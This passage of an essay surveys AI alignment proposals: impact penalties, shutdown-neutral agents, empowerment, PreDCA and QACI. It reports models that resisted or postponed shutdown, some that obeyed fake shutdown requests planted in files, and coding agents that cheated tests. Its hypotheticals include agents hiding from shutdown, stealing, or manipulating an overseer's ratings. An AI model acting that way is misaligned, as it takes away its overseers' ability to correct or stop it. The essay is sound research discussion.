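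Another reply in the thread, on Christiano's side, was that a sensible overseer would allow for possible misalignment by giving an AI tasks whose results are especially easy to check. This makes delegation safer, but it leaves out the tasks people most need help with.

### What the examples leave to the model

Examples reduce the need for shared concepts in some ways. A debate may turn "is this software safe?" into "which version of the library is installed?", which is much harder to misunderstand. A quantilizer can limit harms that nobody has thought of. Neither method requires a person to find the concepts "harm" or "safe" inside the model.

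But a model trained on examples still has to decide which new cases resemble the old ones. Like the reporters trained on the vault, two models can agree on every example and then behave differently on new cases. A forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that when nobody can grade a task, people have to predict how training will carry over to it, because they can't measure the result. It also warns that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a flaw. If 66 papers all rely on the same faulty instrument and no judge knows about the fault, checking one at random won't expose it.

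An imitator that asks for help would reveal some of these gaps. If a robber sent a swarm of nanobots into the vault, a model trained on the guards' behaviour would have no example to follow, but it could stop and ask the guards what to do. They might not know either, and the diamond could be gone before they decided.

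## Limits on impact, shutdown and human power

Some proposals aim to restrain an AI without specifying what people value. Its builders could limit how much it changes the world, train it not to try to influence when it is switched off, or have it leave people with as many options as possible. Each approach still needs some human concepts, but these concepts may be easier to translate than "harm".

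### Keeping side effects small

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency* that accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once. A factory robot that breaks a machine makes many kinds of goods harder to produce, and one that spills paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Their method, attainable utility preservation, therefore aims to keep an agent able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals. Such an agent will probably stay able to pursue the right goal, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

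The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(*a*) be how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then worked only on that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. With *n* auxiliary goals, the average change is

penalty(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

Suppose three auxiliary goals have values of 10, 8 and 5 if the robot does nothing, and an action would change these to 10, 6 and 1. The changes are 0, 2 and 4, so the penalty is their average, 2. Turner and colleagues instead add up the changes and divide by the sum of the values for doing nothing, which gives 6/23, or about 0.26. They multiply the result by a number λ and subtract the product from the robot's ordinary reward.

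A robot incurs no penalty for a harm that leaves its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals unchanged. If those goals are to stack crates, keep the lights on and reach the far door, the robot can read a worker's diary aloud to her colleagues and still do all three as well as before.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. An agent about to be switched off would be better able to pursue every auxiliary goal if it hid than if it did nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

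Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner where it would stay stuck. Auxiliary goals with random values worked well in most of the tests, and as few as five goals were enough. This suggests that even unrelated goals have a lot in common.

However, the simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 point per step, and each later step counts 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so the method values doing nothing at 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these values, just 1 point, although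 the agent would lose about 250 points if it kept doing nothing and was shut down. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing simulated futures several steps long instead.

In 2020 Turner and other colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a set of much more complicated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, their agent could complete its tasks and avoid many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and adjusts λ according to how often the agent does harm.

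These results depend on how the researchers described the world. The gridworlds contain little besides things such as crates, vases and people, so even a random goal involves something people might care about. In the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one commenter points out that random goals in the real world would mostly be about arrangements of air molecules. Making the agent unable to perceive air molecules would help, but then it might not notice poisonous gas in a room. So a designer who gives the agent no information about values may still have to tell it which differences matter.

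Rohin Shah doubts that an impact measure can be free of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. He imagines a society that cared deeply about being better than machines at games, where AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that uses no information about values must treat AlphaGo the same way in that society and ours, so it either forbids AlphaGo in both or permits a catastrophe in theirs. The same problem arises in less far-fetched cases. Stopping an epidemic and starting one might both change the world enormously, but most people would want an AI to help stop one.

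Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In their tests, the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. This procedure works well for harms that the penalty measures, but changing λ makes no difference in the case of the robot with the diary.

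### An agent that doesn't care when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to make agents accept being switched off. He wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. For example, an agent could prefer making ten paperclips in two days to making five in two days, but it would have no preference between a two-day life and a three-day life, however many paperclips it made in either. Thornley defines preference only by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

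Length is a much easier concept than human welfare, because a computer can count the steps before shutdown and reward the agent accordingly. It is also easier than "resisting shutdown", which depends on what people want. An assistant is resisting shutdown if it manipulates its user into leaving it on, but not if she wants to keep it on because it does good work. Yudkowsky expects an alien mind to lack reflective concepts such as corrigibility, but such a mind could presumably still count steps. Thornley's condition also doesn't specify the agent's other goals, so it could be a backup if training gets those goals wrong.

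One might expect an agent that chooses between lengths at random to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so resisting only changes the probabilities. In his example, an agent that cares about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
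|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, and for both lengths it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another. He also argues that resisting nearly always takes at least a little time or energy.

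The agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. They might still save for retirement, but they might also be reckless. Suppose the agent wants to make money for its user and can either earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn another $100, compared with 1% if it works. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 if it is shut down and $102 is more than $101 if it is not.

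Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about avoiding illegal actions. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, as long as somebody notices the theft and the damage isn't permanent. But "illegal" is a complicated human concept, so the retraining brings back some of the translation that the proposal avoided.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train such an agent, researchers have it play the same short game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In each round it collects coins, and it can press a button that postpones shutdown. Its reward is

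λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *c* is the value of the coins it collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a game of that length, *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. This λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long game in the first two rounds. In the third, another long game multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short game multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember what it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

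Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this with very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues then used neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) and tested the agents in gridworlds they hadn't seen. Ordinary agents always chose the same length in a given gridworld. The new agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often. They also collected 11–18% more of the coins available for the length they chose.

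Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of such games. In 1,000 new games, it chose the longer option 436 times and the shorter option 564 times, and always took the best coin available. The researchers then gave it 100 scenarios in which it could gain more expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with ordinary training.

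This is an improvement, but it isn't what Thornley's theory predicts. The other option gave a higher reward for a given length, so a fully neutral agent should have chosen it every time. A figure of 47% looks more like a habit of choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether their agents behave as the theory predicts when the time of shutdown is uncertain. They also acknowledge that training this property robustly might be as hard as alignment itself.

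Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method makes agents much less useful. A perfectly neutral agent would press the button only half the time, even if pressing it allowed the agent to collect a million coins instead of two. Thornley answers that this matters less once the agent is uncertain about when it will stop. For instance, it would give up $1 today for $3 tomorrow if it might still be running then. Thorstad's objection still applies when the agent could do more good by staying on and nobody wants to switch it off.

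### The concepts that come back

Counting the steps before shutdown is easy, but someone must decide what shutdown means. Thornley defines it as receiving a particular signal. This keeps a rubbish-collecting robot from walking into traffic, because if a car hit it, it would lose the use of its body without shortening its trajectory. But the robot has the same reason to stop people from cutting its power without sending the signal.

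The agent might also block shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its off-switch because that is the best site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all. This avoids defining "interference" for the agent, but the people who install the switches still have to think of what might block them.

The agent could also make something else that resists shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn whether surviving to the end would bring in $3 or nothing, and it can build a robot now that will resist shutdown only if the answer is $3. In Thornley's example, the robot makes a larger share of long lives profitable, which raises their average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33, while the average for short lives stays at $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it costs little enough. Thornley expects such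 robots to be expensive and easy to spot. He also points out that an agent can make exact copies of itself, which would be neutral too, whereas making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process.

Even so, people who want to rule out such successors must decide what counts as one. Many servers run a small program that restarts other programs when they stop. An agent that installs such a program might be doing routine maintenance or making itself hard to switch off.

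### Whether current models stop when told

Several experiments have tested whether ordinary models accept shutdown. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

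*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into records of programming work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

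Without the signature check, the rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But models are sometimes right to ignore a request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ignored only 4% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

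So "stop when told" also depends on who gives the order. With a signature, the model no longer has to judge from the wording whether a message comes from someone with authority. A thief with a stolen key could still stop the vault's AI, but keeping a key safe is a more familiar problem than defining authority.

Some models refused a request even after verifying it. Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked to postpone shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Better translation wouldn't have helped here, because the model seems to have understood the request and put its task first.

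### Giving people more options

An assistant could also help someone without knowing what they want, by giving them more control over what happens next. Researchers measure this control by a person's empowerment, which is the mutual information between their next few actions and the state of the world afterwards:

E = I(actions; later state).

Suppose a guard picks one of four doors at random, each leading to a different room. Her choice determines which room she enters, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot leaves crates in front of two of the doors, she stays where she is half the time, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will move the crates without needing to ask where she is going.

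This avoids the problem of reversed preferences, because the robot doesn't infer any preferences. But it affects other people too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds full of boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random:

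| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In other layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think those assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the others already expected the bystander to move at random.

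Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The designers also had to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and they weighted the two equally. In the vault example, an assistant with this objective would also try to give the thief more options.

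The assistant also has to know who the people are and what counts as one of their actions. In a gridworld, the programmer supplies both. Yang and colleagues note that it may be unrealistic to assume the assistant knows what each of many bystanders can do. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how someone encodes the actions. For example, if the guard's list of actions leaves out speech, an assistant could prevent anyone from hearing her without reducing her empowerment.

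The measure also treats all outcomes as equally worth having. A robot that unlocks a hundred empty cupboards may increase the guard's empowerment more than one that unlocks the cupboard that holds her medicine. The robot doesn't need to be told what she values, but someone still has to describe the world so that the options it counts are roughly the ones that matter to her.

### Undo buttons and the rare remainder

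Shah suggested a simpler kind of limit, which is to make an AI act slowly and give it an undo button. He compared this to nuclear power plants, which he assumed have several ways to shut down. He accepted that people would still have to translate "undo" and "slow" for the machine, but thought this might be easier than translating everything they want. An AI told to cure cancer might still plan to kill everyone, but people would have time to stop it.

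Wentworth replied that "reversible" is itself a human concept. If a robot moves a chair and puts it back, people would call this reversible, even though the air in the room never returns to exactly its earlier state. They wouldn't call burning the only copy of a letter reversible. To tell these cases apart, a machine needs to know which differences matter to people, and it needs the same knowledge to measure its impact.

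Wentworth also thought that "slow" would have to mean slow enough for a person to double-check the AI's work, which would make the AI too expensive to compete. Shah expected the cost to be manageable, because people could check simple tasks until they trusted the AI with them, then let it do those tasks faster and move on to checking harder ones. Wentworth doubted that the AI would learn much from these checks. He didn't expect a few more rounds of feedback to correct a misunderstanding that had survived millions of rounds in training, although he granted that the later feedback might be of higher quality.

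Another commenter proposed splitting the work between a slow AI that makes creative plans and a fast one that only follows orders, with people checking the messages between them. Wentworth answered that predictable steps can still add up to a surprising result. For example, he can know what every line of a program does and still be surprised by what the whole program does.

Shah hoped to eliminate 95% of the problems, but whether that is enough depends on how the damage is distributed. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, of which 95 do one unit of damage each and the other five do 1,000 units each. Preventing the 95 small ones removes less than 2% of the damage. An undo button that reversed 95% of mistakes, and worked equally well on large and small ones, would remove about 95% of the damage. Wentworth expects the first case, in which most of the damage remains.

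The pattern probably varies between systems. An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time to undo it. When a chemical tank starts to overheat, a thermometer shows the problem in time, so a narrow translation may be enough. But if a thief leaves a perfect fake in the vault, the owner has no reason to press the button.

Shah also acknowledged that an AI optimising for something might deliberately stop people from pressing the button. Thornley's proposal is meant to prevent that, but it wouldn't help the owner recognise the fake.

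## Pointing at a person instead of at concepts

The vault's owner could tell the AI who she is instead of explaining diamonds and thieves. Her concepts are already in her head, so the designer would only need a pointer to her and a rule for deriving a goal from her mind. In the most ambitious proposals of this kind, both are mathematical formulas.

### Which programs are running

Vanessa Kosoy has worked out one such proposal in some detail. She first called it PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance") and later physicalist superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her account of her research programme, presents it as an informal sketch of something researchers might eventually prove safe.

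In standard theories, an ideal agent describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations, so two agents with different cameras have goals about different things. It's hard to define what it would mean for them to want the same thing. Kosoy's AI would instead describe the world in terms of which programs are running in it and what they output. A person counts as a program that takes in what she perceives and outputs what she does.

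The mathematics comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world runs. Roughly, a program is running if its output could not be different without the world being different too.

Suppose there are only two programs, A and B, and each outputs 0 or 1. If the physical facts are compatible with the output pairs (1, 0) and (1, 1) but not with (0, 0) or (0, 1), they determine A's output but not B's, so A is running and B isn't.

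Different hypotheses can use completely different physics, but they all produce the same kind of list, which contains programs and their outputs. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy suggests that this list gives different agents a shared domain of truth. De Blanc's temperature-seeking agent lost its goal when its new physics had no clearly defined atoms. An agent whose goal is about programs wouldn't have this problem, and nobody would have to match its concepts with anyone else's.

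However, people's values must then be about programs. Some values fit this well. For example, whether a person who vanished ten years ago is living happily somewhere could be a question about whether a certain mind is running. It's less obvious which program has to run for a diamond to be in a vault. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts from the view that existing just means being a computation that the universe carries out, so its supporters would say that diamonds are computations too. If the diamond's owner disagrees, someone would need to restate what she wants in terms of programs.

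The original theory also allowed only goals for which running an extra computation never makes things worse, so an AI couldn't treat running a program that suffers as bad. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform.

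### Scoring possible goals

The AI must next decide which programs are agents and what they want. Let π* be a program's actual policy and U a utility function it might have. PreDCA measures how well the program does by U with

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)],

where π is the policy of a randomly chosen program. If only one random program in 1,024 does at least as well, g is 10 bits. The proposal then subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest description of U, and makes each U's probability proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)). A program is an agent to the extent that some U gets a high score.

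Suppose a guard's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. With invented but consistent numbers, some candidates might score as follows:

| What the guard might want | Bits to describe | Chance that a random program does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the diamond safe | 100 | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 300 |
| To do exactly what the guard does | about 1,000 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0 |
| Nothing at all | almost none | 1 | about 0 |
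| To get the diamond stolen | about 100 | almost 1 | about −100 |

The last three are the kinds of account that Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't rule out by simplicity. Kosoy's formula assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, so a goal that the guard constantly fails to achieve gets a low score. Armstrong and Mindermann thought a normative assumption of this sort was necessary, so the formula is consistent with their theorem. But the assumption is short and doesn't mention any human concepts.

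The result depends heavily on how the random programs are chosen. The table assumes that short programs are more likely than long ones. If instead the guard could face 5,000 situations with two options each, and all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies were equally likely, "Do exactly what the guard does" would score about 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 and probably win. In an example this simple, the programs also need a time limit. Otherwise, a short program could easily match the guard by trying every policy and picking the one that best protects the diamond.

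The formula could also give a higher probability to a goal that is simple but wrong. If "keep a diamond on camera" took 20 fewer bits to describe than "keep the diamond safe", and the guard did equally well by both, the camera goal would be about a million times likelier. But a guard who learned that the camera had been hacked would go and look for the diamond, which should distinguish the two goals. The formula takes this response into account even if it never happens, because it uses the guard's whole policy, not just its past behaviour. This doesn't help with fakes that the guard would never discover.

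*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises another difficulty, which is that the AI could presumably infer a goal exactly only from a perfect agent, whom nobody can improve on. If the AI learns from a real person, its mistakes about the goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy hopes that an AI with much more computing power would still achieve the person's goal better than the person does. She also conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be nearly equivalent. This is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

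Many people object that humans aren't coherent enough to have utility functions. Kosoy replies that the sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, since it's unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still find it useful. Kosoy adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is "good" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the formula would find the values people have in mind when they ask.

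### Picking out the user

The AI should serve only one of the world's many agents. In PreDCA, the candidates were the AI's precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include the programmers' parents and probably many animals, so Kosoy wanted to add a way to classify the precursors.

Her later version looks for a tight causal loop. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it prints on a screen, while it watches her through a camera. Early on, no other agent should affect the AI, and be affected by it, so quickly and directly. For each hypothesis about the world, the procedure is to:

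1. Find all the agents.
2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's goal from the program she was before the AI began to influence her.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring outcomes under each hypothesis by what the user in that hypothesis wants. Because the scoring depends only on the user's past, the AI gains nothing by changing what she wants.

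The loop could still pick out the wrong agent. Suppose the owner has an AI assistant read the screen and draft her replies. The assistant may be in a tighter loop than she is. If both count as users, the procedure rejects the true hypothesis. If only the assistant counts, the vault's AI will serve the assistant. Someone has to set up the room properly, but that is much easier than defining harm.

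It's also unclear where the user begins and ends. Her inputs might be the light on her retinas or the signals reaching her cortex, and her inner monologue might count as an output or as part of how she works. Kosoy expects the boundary to be determined mathematically but says she doesn't know what the result would be for humans.

One critic pointed out that the bridge transform may not detect which programs are really running. Suppose one program checks whether a number is prime and another checks whether it is composite. If only the first runs, its output also determines what the second would output, so both seem to the transform to be running. Kosoy answers that a person produces a huge number of outputs over time, and a program that shares one of them doesn't determine the rest. This addresses the worry about imaginary people better than the worry about what "running" means.

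Simulations create a stranger problem. To explain what its camera records, an AI needs a complicated rule for getting from the laws of physics to pixels. Beings in another universe could simulate the AI and write its observations somewhere that is easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. Since each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a simulation hypothesis that is 50 bits shorter would start out about a quadrillion times more likely. The AI might then do whatever the simulators reward.

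Kosoy's AI doesn't give its own viewpoint this special role. She conjectures that two such agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. To fool the AI, simulators would also have to simulate the user, who is in front of its camera, so the pointer would still pick her out. But a crude simulation of her that doesn't register as an agent might be enough to fool the AI. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it may not apply to people, who may not reason like Kosoy's agents.

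If everything worked, the AI would maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's starting beliefs. It would update those beliefs using more evidence and computing power than she has, so it need not repeat her mistakes. Wentworth's choice between the human's world model and the AI's better one would become less stark, because the AI would start with hers and improve it.

### Pointing at a file

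Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, points at a piece of data instead of an agent. The AI generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to the user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. After that, its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

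The user's first hypothetical question might be how to describe human values in mathematics. The next would include her previous answer and ask her to improve it, and so on until an answer began with an agreed phrase followed by a formula. The AI would maximise whatever that formula described. It would never have to interpret English, because the text passes unchanged from one imagined day to the next. The user does all the translating, though the AI has to predict what she would write.

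A long random file makes a good landmark because it almost certainly won't appear anywhere else by chance. Even across 2³⁰⁰ places, the chance that a particular 1,000-bit string would appear by luck is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰.

Finding the file is easier than replacing it. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver", which splits the world *w* into the question *q* and everything else, *c*, and a function F that puts a file back into *c*, so that F(*c*, *q*) = *w*. To ask a different question *q*′, the AI considers the world F(*c*, *q*′), works out what would happen over the next day, and uses a similar carving to read the answer.

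The many ways to carve the world can agree about the real file while disagreeing about every other one. For instance, F might replace a backup on the owner's computer, or the copy on the AI's own disk after the AI has sent the file. In either case, the owner still reads the original question and gives her original answer. The equation F(*c*, *q*) = *w* holds in all these cases, so it can't show which carving is right. The pointer has the same problem as the human simulator, since it fits the one case that people can check and may be wrong in all the cases that matter.

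In the rough sketch, carvings would return garbage in the great majority of worlds, and the hope is that the right answers will outweigh the noise. That's reasonable if the failures are unrelated. Suppose 1% of the carvings, by weight, give the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over a million wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets only about 0.0001%, so the right one stands out. But if 5% of the carvings hit the backup, they all return the same wrong answer, which outweighs the right one by five to one.

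Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* turns the plan into mathematics, and they believe they have filled in most of the critical details. But mathematics can't settle what would happen during the imagined days. If each day had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a mistake that nobody later fixed, a chain of 3,000 days would avoid such mistakes only about 5% of the time. Someone in the imagined world might also build a dangerous AI that took over the user's computer and wrote the answer itself. Asking many people to check one another would help with the mistakes but probably not with the dangerous AI.

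### Letting people decide later

These proposals are forms of indirect normativity, in which designers specify a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Paul Christiano described an early version in 2012. He imagined a simulated person with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they needed, who would write down a utility function for the AI to maximise. The AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, only reason about its outcome.

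Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center now prefers a more local approach, in which the AI would use the person's current preferences to keep them safe and help them learn about the world. It would defer to their future self on questions that are too hard for them now. This approach doesn't require a formula for a brain or an imagined committee of sages. But the AI could influence what the future self thinks, because it will be around while that self develops.

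Suppose repairing the vault's lock is worth 6 points to the owner, and telling her soothing stories about the lock is worth 1. The stories also cheer her up, which makes her add 8 points to whatever she is judging. An AI that maximizes her rating will tell the stories, because they earn 9 points and the repair earns only 6. Her rating then has the same flaw as the camera's reading, since changing it is easier than protecting the diamond.

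Winer's local version therefore needs decoupled feedback, which separates the person's judgment from the AI's influence on it. One way is to ask the owner about one action while the AI carries out another, chosen independently. If the AI is telling stories when she is asked, her better mood adds 8 points to whichever action she judges, so repairing the lock still beats telling stories by 5.

This works only if the influence affects all her verdicts equally. If the stories raised her opinion only of stories, their average score would be 1 + 8*p*, where *p* is how often the AI tells them. They would score higher than the repair once *p* was above five-eighths. She must also be able to judge an action that the AI hasn't carried out, which she can't do for plans she doesn't understand.

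Separating "better" from "judged better after influence" doesn't require a human concept if all of the AI's influence on the judge is cut off. Kosoy's proposal does this with a point in time and a notion of cause, and QACI does it by asking someone in a hypothetical world the AI can't reach. But some influence is good. If the AI shows the owner how thieves make fake diamonds, her verdicts will change because she knows more, and she would want it to use the new verdicts.

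An AI that defers to its owner's future self therefore has to tell teaching from manipulation, which seems to require a human concept. The owner could say now which kinds of influence she accepts, but the AI would have to apply her answer to kinds she never thought of. Winer suggests that mechanistic anomaly detection might help. Noticing that the reason for a verdict is new isn't enough, though, because learning something and being fooled can both be new reasons. Winer expects it to be years before the center can test any techniques for this.

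Freezing the user's past values avoids all this, but it could prevent her from revising them later. If her values include letting herself or others reconsider, an AI that inferred them correctly would allow it, but if the formula missed that part, she couldn't add it afterwards.

### Is one pointer better than thousands of concepts?

Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, compared with about 8,500 for the earlier codebook for a thousand unrelated goals. The data processing inequality still applies, but the rest of the information about values comes from the person, so nobody has to write it down.

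The 33 bits are enough only if the AI already has a list of people. The formulas for "program", "agent" and "user" have to produce that list under every hypothesis the AI considers plausible. But researchers can study these few definitions in advance, perhaps in small artificial worlds where they know the right answer. I think pointing at a person does reduce the number of concepts that have to match.

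Pointing at a person tolerates errors less well than pointing at concepts. A system with thousands of separately learned concepts might get some wrong and still be useful, but a pointer that selects the assistant instead of the owner gets everything wrong at once. People might not notice the mistake in time, because Kosoy's AI, once confident of its user's goal, would defer to the user only as far as that goal required. Kosoy is fairly pessimistic about corrigibility, which she considers an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalise.

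This approach also still relies on natural abstractions. The formula must divide the world into agents and assign them goals roughly as people would, though nobody has to assume that an alien mind would have the concept "diamond". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* speculates that AI systems may come to behave like the agents in its theory because the theory captures something deep about agency. That is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, applied to minds instead of objects such as trees. It could be true even if the hypothesis fails for most everyday concepts. But Yudkowsky expects the worst mismatches in concepts about minds, where the concepts depend on how the thinker works.

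## Whether capable models already do the translation

Kosoy designed her formula for an AI that might start out with no knowledge of people. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already have most of the concepts that other schemes try to define, measure or point at.

A model has to learn what people mean by "harm", "permission" and "fake" to predict the next line of a court judgment or a thriller about a jewel theft. If an owner asks such a model to keep her diamond safe, she needn't add that a picture of it doesn't count. Training has already built the mapping from her words to the model's concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis also matters less, because a model can learn human concepts from human text even if nothing else in the world would lead it to them. On this view, the only remaining problem is making the model act on what it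 understands.

Text also contains information that a set of labelled examples may lack. A model couldn't learn from the easy cases in the vault that mirroring matters for a dog but not for a diamond. It could work this out if it had read enough about chemistry and about what people want for their pets.

Much of the evidence from current models fits this view, including two failures that don't look like misunderstandings. The coding agents that cheated nearly always recognised that the test contradicted the instructions, and Kimi K3 asked to postpone a shutdown after confirming that it was genuine.

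### The argument over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should have made researchers at MIRI more optimistic because it usually did what its users meant. MIRI researchers had earlier used examples in which a request is carried out in a way nobody intended. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that hears a wish to get someone's mother away from a burning building and throws her out of it. Nate Soares had used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron and floods the room.

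Barnett's argument depends on separating three things:

- **Understanding.** A model understands human values if it can work out what people want. It might still lie about this or say nothing.
- **Value identification.** People have a function they can actually use, which takes an outcome and returns how good it is.
- **Caring.** The model tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

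His claim is about value identification. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. MIRI's researchers had expected this to be hard, and many of their arguments relied on human values being complicated. He accepts that MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

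They replied that getting an AI to know what humans value had never been the main problem. Soares has long said that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful mind at any target at all. He remembers people saying that of course an AI could learn what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some of them, and that the hard part was making it care. Defenders of this position add that an AI's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing similar corrects its preferences. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early.

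MIRI's own writings support both sides. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a system able to work out its operators' goals must also be built to pursue them, a point Soares now emphasises. But in the same passage, MIRI called it implausible, perhaps impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could use, which is closer to Barnett's account.

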